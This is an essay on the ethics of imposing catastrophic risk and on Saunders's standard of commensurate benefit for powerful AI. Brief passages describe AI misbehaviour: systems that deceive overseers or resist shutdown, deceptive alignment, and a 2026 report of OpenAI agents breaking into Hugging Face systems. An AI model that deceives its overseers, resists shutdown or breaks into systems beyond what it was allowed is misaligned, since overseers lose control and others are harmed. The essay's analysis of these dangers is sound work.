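# When may anyone impose a risk of catastrophe on others? The standard of commensurate benefit and the development of powerful AI

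## What does it mean to impose a catastrophic risk on other people?

To impose a risk on other people is to expose them to a chance of harm they did not choose. Motorists do this to pedestrians, and the owners of a chemical plant do it to the town next door. Philosophers who study the ethics of risk ask when such acts are permissible and what could justify them. Most of their examples are small-scale, but the same questions arise when the possible harm is a catastrophe. In recent years, philosophers and AI researchers have asked them of the companies that develop powerful artificial intelligence (AI).

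*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a hypothetical taxi ride. A passenger is traveling with two close family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström takes it as obvious that a sane passenger would say no.

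Häggström then turns to August 2025, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release a new AI model called GPT-5. As in the taxi example, someone hoped for a useful result and risked a terrible one, but Häggström sees three differences. First, the probability in the taxi example is known, while nobody has a reliable figure for the release of a new AI model. Second, the possible harm and benefit are both vastly larger. The jump puts four lives at risk, whereas an AI system that seized control from humans might kill all eight billion people alive, and a widely used model could do far more good than saving five minutes. Third, the driver asked his passengers, while Altman had asked few or none of the people whose lives were in question.

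Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The point about stakes is less straightforward than he suggests, because the benefit grows along with the harm, and the taxi comparison does not show which grows more.

### Risk, uncertainty and expected value

The word "risk" has several meanings, and writers on AI often move between them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, lists five common ones, and his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Risk* (2007), opens with the same list. A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen, such as lung cancer in a smoker, or the cause of that event, in this case smoking. It can also be the probability of the event, or that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be. Finally, decision theorists speak of a decision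 "under risk" when the person deciding knows the probabilities.

All five senses of "risk" apply to the taxi example. The crash is the unwanted event, the jump is its cause, and the probability of a crash is 1%. With four people in the car, the expected number of deaths is 4 × 0.01, or 0.04. The passenger decides under risk because Häggström specifies the probability.

Multiplying probability by severity gives one part of a more general quantity, expected value. To find the expected value of an action, one lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability and adds up the results:

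expected value = (probability of outcome 1 × value of outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × value of outcome 2) + …

Suppose that everyone in the taxi has 40 years left to live. A 1% chance of losing those years is an average loss of 0.4 years per person, or nearly five months. In return, each person gets a 99% chance of saving five minutes. The expected loss from the jump far outweighs the gain, and no plausible change to the assumptions would reverse that.

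Expected value leaves out some features of a risk, such as whether many people would die together. Suppose the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die together. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second, so anyone who counts only expected deaths must prefer the risk of the larger accident. Hansson points out that this rules out a common form of caution, in which people try to avoid large disasters even when doing so means more expected deaths. Whether such caution is reasonable matters a good deal when the disaster is the largest possible one.

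In decision theory, uncertainty means that the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. An engineer who has watched thousands of identical valves in service can say how often they fail, but for a new type of valve she has only an expert guess, perhaps a range. Hansson adds that probabilities are hardly ever known with certainty outside textbook cases involving fair dice and coins, so nearly all real decisions involve some uncertainty. Treating a probability as known is a simplification that is often sensible for the old valve but much less so for the new one.

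Uncertainty can also exist where there is no danger. Someone may not know whether a grass snake is poisonous, although it is harmless. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before the test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that ignited the atmosphere and ended life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report, dated 1946, by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead anyway. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who ordered the test did not, and their decision has to be assessed on what they knew at the time.

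People can therefore disagree about a risk because they estimate its probability differently or because some are more cautious than others, and these two kinds of disagreement are easy to confuse. A pessimist assigns bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence best supports, while a cautious person may accept the same probabilities as everyone else and still choose the option with the least chance of the worst outcome. Two people who both put the chance of a crash at 1% can disagree about whether to jump, and further study of bridges would not resolve their disagreement.

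A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. "Existential risk" is a narrower term for a chance of extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Definitions vary, even within one company, so figures for "catastrophic risk" from different sources may not measure the same thing. According to OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company's older *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

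### Risks taken, accepted and imposed

Measuring a risk by its probability and severity leaves out who bears it and how they came to bear it. Hansson gives the example of two people on top of a high building. One throws a brick at a person in the street, and the other throws a brick without first checking that nobody is underneath. If each has a one in twenty chance of hitting someone, the first because he aims badly and the second because the street is busy, the two risks are equal in size. But the first is trying to hurt someone and the second is only reckless, and a moral assessment has to distinguish between them.

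The careless thrower is the closer parallel to an AI developer. He wants to get rid of a brick and does not mean to hurt anyone, but he lets other people bear the risk that it hits them. Part of his fault is that he did not look before throwing it.

Hansson also distinguishes risks by the position of the person exposed. For example, the taxi could have the same 1% chance of crashing in three different situations. If the driver is alone and nobody is near the bridge, she exposes only herself to the risk when she jumps the gap. If she has passengers who hear the odds and agree, she exposes them to a risk they accept. If the passengers are asleep, or the car might land on the ship's crew, she imposes a risk on people who have not accepted it.

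Not all moral theories give weight to these differences. Utilitarianism, in its usual form, judges an act by its total consequences for everyone. The reference article *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism draws no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some gain and exposing someone else to the same danger for the same gain. Most people do draw this distinction, which is why there is a separate term, "risk imposition", for acts that expose others.

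An act can impose a risk on others even if no harm results. Philosophers call this a "pure" risk imposition, as Smith explains in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*. Someone who carelessly throws a brick that lands on empty pavement has still imposed a risk on whoever might have been walking there. Calling an act a risk imposition doesn't condemn it, because the term also covers much innocent behaviour. Smith's example is a man who puts a slice of bread in his toaster, since toasters occasionally start fires, which can spread to the neighbours.

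A single AI project can put people in all three positions. Engineers who build a system can consider the danger when they choose their work. Customers chose to use the product, though few would say they had agreed to a risk of catastrophe. A farmer who has never used a chatbot has made neither choice, but human extinction would kill him too.

### How powerful AI could cause a catastrophe

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* to mean systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, work unaided on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at once. One fear is that people will lose control of such systems and be unable to regain it, or able to do so only at extreme cost. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, says this would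 require systems to have abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them in that way, and enough access to the world to do damage. The tendency could arise without anyone intending it, because developers train AI systems on examples and rewards and cannot fully predict what the systems learn. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behaviour conflicts in this way with what people intended. A far more capable misaligned system might deceive its overseers or resist being shut down. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities that loss of control would require. The concern became less abstract in 2026, when agents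 built by OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the agents had refrained from manipulating people but had taken other actions that went against the spirit of the values they were taught.

The other main fear is misuse. Amodei worries most about biology. Someone able to make and release a dangerous pathogen today has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose, so few people have both the skill and the wish to kill. An AI system that guided malicious people of ordinary ability through each step would give them the skill. Pachocki expects misuse and loss of control to become harder to separate, since an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its trainer wanted. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio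 and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Amodei rejects the argument that disaster is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considers the danger real. In May 2023 he, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

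### The decisions that create the risk

A company imposes such a risk through a series of decisions to train a system, use it internally, release it, and go on building larger ones. The danger to outsiders can begin well before the public hears of a product.

Much of an AI system's training now consists of letting it attempt tasks with software tools and rewarding success. A system with strong hacking skills could break out of its training environment. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of such skills in Astra, a model then in development. The label means, roughly, that a model can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company halted reward-based training for two weeks on its latest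 models intended for release while it strengthened its safeguards. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold.

Internal use follows training and often overlaps with it. Staff test the new model, write code with it and use it in further research. Häggström observes that testing is a form of deployment, because if a model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first people exposed to it. When OpenAI raised its security requirements for Astra, it paused the internal activities that fell short of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, later wrote that OpenAI also made the model pass an alignment evaluation before more of its staff could use it.

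Release makes the system available to the public, including people who want to misuse it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it later, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot take them back, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

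The decision to keep scaling up AI concerns models that do not exist yet. Developers have made AI more capable largely by training it with more computing power, and they increasingly use existing models to help build the next ones. If AI systems took over most of that work, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope this process will produce a breakthrough in safety research, while many safety experts fear that AI's other abilities would grow faster than anyone's capacity to keep the systems aligned. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that AI was already speeding up parts of the research but that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening, and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely".

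## What does the standard of commensurate benefit require?

Lehane's condition does not settle how safe is safe enough, or whether a large benefit could make up for the remaining danger. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, had proposed an answer two years earlier in *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024). It sets out eight principles for people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can. The second contains the standard of commensurate benefit. If a risk to others is not negligible, Saunders writes, "there is no moral justification for taking the risk without some commensurate benefit".

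### A disagreement at OpenAI

Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's Alignment and Superalignment teams, which prepared for the possibility that the company would build AGI and then make systems smarter than most people. He started thinking about principles when OpenAI was discussing whether to adopt its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, AI systems acting on their own, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A system at the framework's "Critical" level might be able to attack all software, create a new pathogen that could kill millions, or do AI research unaided and so set off runaway self-improvement.

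The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level. Saunders recalls a senior executive asking, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the High or Critical level unless the company could first reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and Saunders gives it some credit for that. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. Saunders later resigned, having lost trust in the company's leadership.

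The executive's question was reasonable. If a model able to break into any software could also find and repair the flaws before criminals used them, withholding it might be more dangerous than releasing it. A person who judged each case by its likely consequences would want the freedom to release it.

Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s, invited to join the Manhattan Project. There were plausible arguments from consequences for joining, and also for dropping the bombs on Japan. But he worries that someone who simply picks the action with the best predicted results makes no allowance for having misunderstood the world, or for being influenced by colleagues and by people who set out to mislead them. He therefore looks for rules that would work well in many possible worlds, including ones where the person following them is wrong. He compares this to rule consequentialism, the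 view that people should follow whichever rules would have the best results if others in a similar position adopted them too. Act consequentialism, by contrast, judges each act separately by its own results.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where Saunders also posted the essay, replied that an act consequentialist would not have to change theories to reach much the same principles. If she were humble enough about her own reasoning, she would adopt them because she would know how badly people handle complex and unfamiliar problems. This seems right in theory, but in practice it matters when people have to exercise that humility. When a launch date is approaching and a competitor is close behind, they can find reasons to trust their own judgment just this once, and a rule they wrote down a year earlier makes this harder.

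Principle 2 is also more permissive than the commitment Saunders had argued for at OpenAI. That commitment depended only on the level of risk. Under Principle 2, the executive could release his Critical system if he had strong enough evidence that it would do more good than harm.

### The argument step by step

Saunders presents the principle as a heading and a few lines of notes. Applied to AI and written out in full, the reasoning is roughly as follows:

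1. It is wrong to impose a non-negligible risk of catastrophe on other people unless a commensurate benefit justifies it.
2. Nobody can tell whether a risk is negligible, or whether a benefit is commensurate, without assessing them as thoroughly as possible.
3. Such assessments can be badly wrong, and people with a stake in going ahead tend to err in favour of going ahead.
4. Nobody can undo a catastrophe, whereas a developer who has waited too long can usually still proceed.
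5. Therefore, nobody should impose a risk of this kind without overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the risks.
6. Some decisions about powerful AI impose a non-negligible risk of catastrophe.
7. Therefore, developers should not take those decisions without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

Saunders supports the sixth step by predicting that, as AI improves, companies will face a series of such decisions, gambling each time on whether their latest system has become dangerous. The fourth step reflects his remark that he fears the harms of action more than those of inaction when a failure would be unrecoverable. One could challenge this step, since people who die while a developer waits cannot be brought back either.

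The reasoning combines three demands that are easy to confuse: a duty to assess the risk, a ban on imposing non-negligible risks without a commensurate benefit, and a requirement of overwhelming evidence of net benefit.

The ban does not imply the demand for overwhelming evidence. Suppose a company thinks that releasing a model is 60% likely to do more good than harm, and the release does turn out that way. The company has respected the ban, though its evidence was far from overwhelming. To show that it acted wrongly, Saunders needs the further points about error, bias and irreversible harm. Someone who thinks that careful companies make fairly honest estimates could accept the ban and still require only a balance of probabilities.

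The ban also does not strictly imply the duty to assess. A company that released a model without testing it might comply with the ban by luck, because the danger happened to be tiny and the benefit large. Like Hansson's careless brick thrower, it would be at fault for not looking. The duty follows from the ban only if we add that people should not gamble on whether their own conduct is permissible when others' lives depend on it. The duty to assess is an even weaker starting point, because a company could study a risk carefully, estimate it at 5%, and go ahead anyway.

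Of the three demands, the demand for overwhelming evidence comes closest to implying the other two. Evidence that strong rarely turns up unless somebody has looked for it, and anyone who has it can be nearly sure that the benefit outweighs the risk. If "commensurate" means only that the benefit outweighs the risk, then anyone who meets the evidence demand almost certainly complies with the ban too. If the benefit must also be of the right kind, for example by reaching the people exposed to the risk, then even conclusive evidence of a net benefit would not be enough.

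One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, an earlier set of guidelines, also uses the word "commensurate", but applies it to precautions. It calls for planning and mitigation "commensurate with" the expected impact of AI risks. Conn (2017) interviewed six researchers and philosophers about this principle in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* One of them, Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University, asked what the precautions should match, which could be the probability of the harm, its severity, or the two multiplied together.

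It is similarly ambiguous whether the benefit must match the expected harm or the severity of the harm if it occurs. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths. The benefit would have to be worth 8,000 lives to match the expected harm, but eight billion to match the severity. Saunders compares benefits with costs as a ratio, which suggests that he has expected harm in mind.

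"Overwhelming" is just as hard to define. Saunders uses the first nuclear test as an example. He thinks he could have accepted it because calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the atmosphere would not ignite. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he considers even a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the world probably too high. A reader of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the history. The reader said that Enrico Fermi and others kept checking the calculations until the day of the test, and would not have done so if they had been satisfied. If that is right, either the test failed the standard or "overwhelming" allows more doubt than the word suggests.

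### What a developer would have to show

To meet the standard, a developer needs a net-benefit case, an argument that weighs the evidence of risks against that of benefits. Saunders lists four minimum requirements: the developer must discuss external costs, assess risks and benefits with similar rigour, show that benefits exceed costs by a significant margin, and submit the case to independent reviewers.

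An external cost is one that falls on people outside a transaction, as when smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing. A company has little commercial reason to count such costs unless the law makes it pay them. In a letter about SB 1047, a proposed AI safety law in California, Anthropic argued that relying on legal liability should appeal to sceptics, who could "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril. Saunders objects that other people would share the peril. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company that sees no danger, and Saunders expects the first AI catastrophe to come from somebody who miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it.

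Assessing benefits and risks with similar rigour stops a developer from accepting claims of benefit on weaker evidence than claims of risk. If a company counts future cancer cures as a benefit based on general reasoning about what very capable AI could do, it cannot dismiss loss of control as speculative when the argument for that danger is of the same type. Likewise, a critic who will not count the cures until a clinical trial has confirmed them should not rest the case against release on an untested scenario. Saunders expects the evidence about AI to be weaker than the physics behind the nuclear test, and he ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer from mathematical proof down to "vibes".

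Independent review is meant to catch bias. Saunders believes that people who have spent a lot of time building a system, or even making it safe, find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. His experience at OpenAI gave him another reason to want outside reviewers. He writes that the company could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressed her to sign an agreement that stopped her from telling the public or the government. Departing staff who refused such agreements stood to lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI took steps to undo the arrangement after it became public.

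Reviewers can only check what they can see. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends that the scientific community be able to study the latest models and criticise the safety case, which is the developer's argument that the system will not behave dangerously. The public would know what the systems can do and be able to observe the people making the hard decisions. Model weights would stay secret to keep them from terrorists.

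### Why not simply cap the risk?

Saunders writes that, ideally, a safety case would hold the risk below an acceptable level no matter how useful the system was. With such a cap, nobody would have to predict how many diseases AI will cure or decide how many cures make up for a given chance of disaster, and a company could not justify exceeding the limit by promising greater benefits.

He doubts that it will work, because people may not understand AI systems and the world well enough to bound the risk so tightly. He expects developers to need a "safety-benefits analysis" instead, modelled on cost-benefit analysis. The benefits would include scientific and economic progress and any reduction in other dangers, as when AI strengthens defences against attack. The result would be an overall judgment on whether to deploy the system or do more safety work first.

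Weighing a risk against its benefits also requires some idea of the risk's size, but it can require less knowledge than showing that the risk is below a cap. Suppose that society sets the cap at one in a million and that the best available evidence shows only that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. The developer cannot show that it meets the cap, but it could still argue that the benefits would easily justify a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the evidence sets no useful upper limit on the risk, the developer cannot make this argument either.

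Counting benefits also gives companies more ways to justify the risks they impose. Saunders warns that if nobody else develops good frameworks, the public will be stuck with whatever companies put together to defend decisions they already wanted to make. In 2024 he thought the analysis should be fairly straightforward for existing systems, because they could not cause serious harm. By August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rely on that argument for Astra.

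### The safety margin

Saunders rejects estimated benefits of only 1.1 times the estimated costs as insufficient. He suggests that ten times might be enough, provided the developer is confident that it has not made a tenfold error.

To see why the proviso matters, suppose a developer estimates the expected harm from a release at 1,000 lives. In one version, the estimated benefit is equivalent to saving 1,100 lives, and in another, 10,000. The estimates of harm and benefit could each be wrong by a factor of ten. The table gives the true ratio of benefit to harm when the developer has underestimated the harm or overestimated the benefit. A ratio below 1 means the release does more harm than good.

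| Estimated benefit ÷ estimated harm | Both estimates correct | One wrong by a factor of ten | Both wrong by a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

If the estimated benefit is 1.1 times the estimated harm, a single tenfold error can make the actual harm about nine times the benefit. If the estimated benefit is ten times the harm, the two are equal after one such error. But if the harm is ten times greater than estimated and the benefit ten times smaller, the release kills 10,000 people and saves 1,000. The estimated benefit would have to be a hundred times the estimated harm for the actual benefit to match the actual harm after both errors.

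The harm might also be ten times smaller than the developer thinks, or the benefit ten times larger. If high and low errors were equally likely for both, the average harm and the average benefit would rise by the same factor, and the ratio between them would stay at 1.1. Someone who cared only about expected value would then need no margin. So the possibility of error doesn't justify a margin unless there is some reason to expect the errors to favour release.

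Wishful thinking is one such reason. Another is what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, which affects even people with no bias. It arises whenever someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

Suppose a company has three plans for releasing a model, each of which would do exactly as much good as harm. The company's analysts do not know this, and their estimate of each plan's net benefit is, at random, either 100 units too high or 100 units too low. With only one plan, the company would see a false benefit half the time. With three, the chance that all of them look bad is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. Seven times out of eight, at least one plan seems to be worth 100 units, and the company chooses it. Each estimate was unbiased when the analysts made it, but choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans they overrated as well as plans that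 are good.

Bias makes this worse. If hopeful analysts err on the high side three times out of four, all three plans look bad only one time in 64, so the company almost always finds a plan that appears worth doing.

The usual remedy is to lower the estimate for the winning option, and to lower it more when the estimates are less reliable. A fixed tenfold margin is a crude way to do this, because it would be much too strict for a type of valve with thousands of hours of service and perhaps too lenient for the first AI system of its kind. Independent reviewers can also help by making a fresh estimate of the chosen plan, which will not contain the lucky error that got the plan chosen, although it may share other mistakes with the original.

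### The dispute over the tenfold figure

One commenter on LessWrong thought that a tenfold margin would probably cripple many responsible developers, but was not confident that it was too high, and noted that a crippling policy can still be a good one. The commenter's first example was ordinary security. AI companies did not reliably protect the secrets of how they train their models, and if a thief could do great damage with those secrets, the companies were imposing a large risk just by continuing their work. Even a fairly responsible company might be unable to show benefits ten times as large as that risk without spending a ruinous amount on security.

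The second example was a race between two governments. Suppose that an American project would run an 8% risk of an AI takeover, that a more careless Chinese project would run a 50% risk, and that these estimates are sound. If the American project could eliminate the Chinese risk by going first, it would avert 6.25 times as much risk as it imposed (50 ÷ 8). A rule requiring a tenfold margin would forbid this and leave the world facing the larger risk.

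The result depends on whether one counts the harm that the American project would cause separately from the harm it would fail to prevent, as the commenter does. Someone who looked only at the total danger would compare 8% with 50% and see no harm that needed a margin. Saunders addresses this kind of rivalry in his separate principles on racing, under which developers should, among other things, check how close their rivals really are.

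Another comment suggested dropping the number and asking instead how many people without conflicts of interest have thought carefully about the decision, how varied they are, and whether most of them think it is good for humanity. The commenter would be fairly happy to proceed, while still trying for a deal with China, if the developer had published its safety case, researchers around the world had examined the danger of deceptive alignment (in which an AI system hides its real aims behind good behaviour), and nearly all of them thought that certain precautions would probably deal with it. But if the only experts to have studied the case closely were company employees and about ten advisers picked by the government, or if large and serious groups still believed that the precautions would fail, going ahead would make the commenter wonder whether their own side was in the wrong.

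A reply called this reasonable but warned that public discussion is sometimes "very insane". Agreement among reviewers also corrects for one person's mistakes only if they don't all make the same mistake, which they might if they all relied on the developer's data. The reviewers also need to know how far benefits must exceed risks. Otherwise, they could all agree that benefits slightly exceed risks and still disagree about whether that is enough.

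Saunders gave up the tenfold margin, at least for percentage points of existential risk. He said he had been mixing up different kinds of decision and that the margin was perhaps "sort of a crutch". He wanted something more like a 95% chance that an action was net-positive, after accounting for possible bias in the decision-maker. He was still suspicious of any case in which the two sides came out almost exactly even.

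This can be stricter than the original rule, although it looks like a concession. The margin needed for 95% confidence depends on how accurate the estimates are. Suppose the estimates of harm and benefit each fall within a factor of two of the truth about two times in three. Suppose also that their errors are independent, equally likely to be high or low, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then the estimated benefit has to be about five times the estimated harm, and the American project passes with a ratio of 6.25. If the estimates fall only within a factor of ten of the truth equally often, the estimated benefit has to be more than 200 times the estimated harm. The second assumption may be more realistic for a new and poorly understood AI system.

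The 95% confidence has to be in the judgment that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. If the standard instead required a 95% chance that events would turn out well, it would permit Häggström's taxi driver to jump the gap, since the jump nearly always succeeds. Saunders can hardly have intended to permit the jump, because its expected benefits plainly do not exceed its expected harms.

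## Why does exposing others to risk need a justification?

Saunders assumes that people who put others in serious danger need a good reason, and he does not derive his standard from a moral theory. Few readers would disagree with the assumption, but moral philosophers have found it hard to explain why such a reason is needed. Most of the risks that people impose on one another never lead to harm, and nobody could live an ordinary life without imposing some. Philosophers' explanations support different versions of the standard, which differ on who has to benefit and whether the number of people in danger matters.

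### Rights against risk

One explanation is that killing someone violates her right to life, so perhaps endangering her life violates a right too. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of such a harm could be and still violate the victim's rights. If any chance at all were enough, human society would be impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Driving through a town or even making toast would violate other people's rights, because each slightly raises their risk of death. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

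A common fix is to limit the right to risks above some threshold of probability. Nozick objected that, in the tradition he was discussing, stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and someone who sets no minimum size for a harm has no obvious ground for setting a minimum probability. Hansson replies that a small chance of a large harm need not count the same as a small harm, but he agrees that rights theorists would have to take the threshold from outside their theory.

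Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a counterexample to the view that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. A man has 100,000 revolvers. One has a bullet in one of its six chambers, and the rest are empty. He picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The neighbour's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, so on this view the man has respected the neighbour's right. Yet a bystander could surely use force to stop him, and a court could punish him.

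Smith also uses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful dose. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance. Under a rule that a risk violates a person's right once it reaches some threshold between these figures, only using the pond violates a right. But if the million risks are independent, using the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000). The rule ignores how many people are exposed, and it has the same flaw when the danger is global. If a new AI system gave everyone on Earth a one in a million chance of dying, no individual's risk would reach the threshold.

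McCarthy's account has no threshold. It holds that every risk, however small, infringes the rights of the person who faces it, but that a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. Other rights work the same way. If someone suddenly falls ill and can save her life only by taking a drug from a neighbour's large stock, she may take it without asking, even though it belongs to him. The account also gives a better answer about the chemical, because dumping it in the river infringes a million people's rights, while dumping it in the pond infringes one person's.

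The view that a right against being exposed to risk can be overridden works less well for trivial activities such as making toast. If a wish for toast can override the right, the right cannot count for much, an objection known as the "cheapening of rights". Some accounts add that whoever overrides a right owes compensation. If every exposure created this debt, a driver would owe something to each resident of every town she passed through, and ordinary activity would again become impractical. She could drive as usual if she owed compensation only for actual harm, but a victim who died could not receive it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay it.

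Smith thinks both repairs rely too heavily on probability, and proposes asking how much explanation a harm would need. If the man with the revolvers shot his neighbour, nobody would need a special explanation, since the bullet had to be in some chamber. If the toaster started a fire that killed the neighbour, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak. On Smith's account, the right covers harms that would be a normal result of the action, meaning that they would need no special explanation, even if they are improbable.

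This could matter for AI. If developers cannot predict what a system will learn, a system with harmful aims might need no special explanation, and the risk would then count as high even at a low probability. But people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous will probably also disagree about which outcomes are normal. Smith also gives only a tentative reason for tying rights to normality, which is that people bear less responsibility for harms that depend on some outside factor going wrong.

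In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) holds, much like Saunders, that people have a right not to face risks of relevant harm from others "without sufficient reasons". He balances this with a limited right to do things that endanger others, because a general ban on risk would restrict freedom too much. He also holds that nobody may sacrifice one person for any number of others, so even a very large total benefit might not be a sufficient reason.

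### Adding up risks and benefits

Judging actions by expected value avoids the problem of paralysis. A one in a billion chance of losing forty years shortens the neighbour's life by a little over a second on average, and a slice of toast may well be worth that. By the same reasoning, a serious risk needs a justification because the expected harm counts against the action and something has to outweigh it.

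This is stricter than Saunders's standard in one respect, because an action must also have at least as high an expected value as any alternative. If a developer could wait a year, keep nearly all the benefits and halve the risk, it ought to wait, even if an immediate release would do more good than harm. But by the same reasoning, a developer can be obliged to take a risk, since withholding a system that would save lives on balance would be just as wrong as releasing one that would cause more deaths than it prevented. Saunders, by contrast, asks for a special justification only from those who impose the danger.

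Hansson's very small chance of fifty deaths is only half as bad, in expected value, as his larger chance of one death, because expected value gives no extra weight to disaster. Someone who would rather accept the risk of the single death must treat each death in the larger accident as more than twice as bad as a death on its own. The calculation assumes that fifty deaths are exactly fifty times as bad as one. A defender of expected value could drop that assumption when a disaster would destroy something beyond the individual lives, such as a town or, in the case of extinction, humanity's future. But once he has put a value on every outcome, he cannot treat a gamble as worse than its average result just because it is a gamble.

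The usual argument for relying on averages is that luck evens out in the long run. Hansson imagines a region that would have 400 road deaths a year with optional seat belts and 300 with compulsory ones. Because there are many separate accidents, a government that makes belts compulsory can be confident of saving about 100 lives a year. It can't be that confident when it makes a single choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing fifty people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but nobody can know which option will kill fewer people.

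Applying one policy to many risky decisions helps because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But Hansson thinks some disasters, such as a nuclear war, are too large for any number of other decisions to offset. Extinction is an even clearer case, because no decisions would follow it. This long-run argument therefore fails for the risks that matter most here, although that does not show that some other rule would do better.

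An expected-value calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one available repairman can fix. If he goes in at once, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory first lets the gas out, he will be safe, but each of 10,000 people nearby will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Anyone who minimises expected deaths must send him in. Many people would do so, but Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse, out of fairness to the repairman. Hansson also describes a polluting industry whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh its harm to health. A national total does not show that the people who live nearby bear all of the health risk and receive only a small share of the benefits.

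### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to face risks that others create, and asks when other considerations override it. He starts with a rule that resembles Saunders's standard and revises it four times.

| Nobody may expose a person to a risk unless… | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit outweighs it | One person can bear the danger for someone else's gain |
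| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | It would stop nearly all traffic, since she gains nothing from strangers' driving |
| she benefits enough herself, or benefits enough from a system in which several people face the same risk | It allows people to exchange only risks of the same kind |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society |
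| it belongs to a system of that kind that is also equitable | Somebody has to say what "equitable" means |

Every rule after the first row requires the benefit to reach the person at risk. Suppose an AI project would give everyone a 1% chance of dying early, an average loss of 0.4 years of life each, and would also lead to medicines that add an average of 0.5 years. In total, the project does more good than harm. But if the medicines reach only half the population, who gain a year each, the other half lose an average of 0.4 years and get nothing. Taken by itself, the project then satisfies the rule in the first row and fails all the others. If the medicines instead gave that second half 0.41 years each and the first half ten, the project would be to everyone's advantage, but few people would call it equitable.

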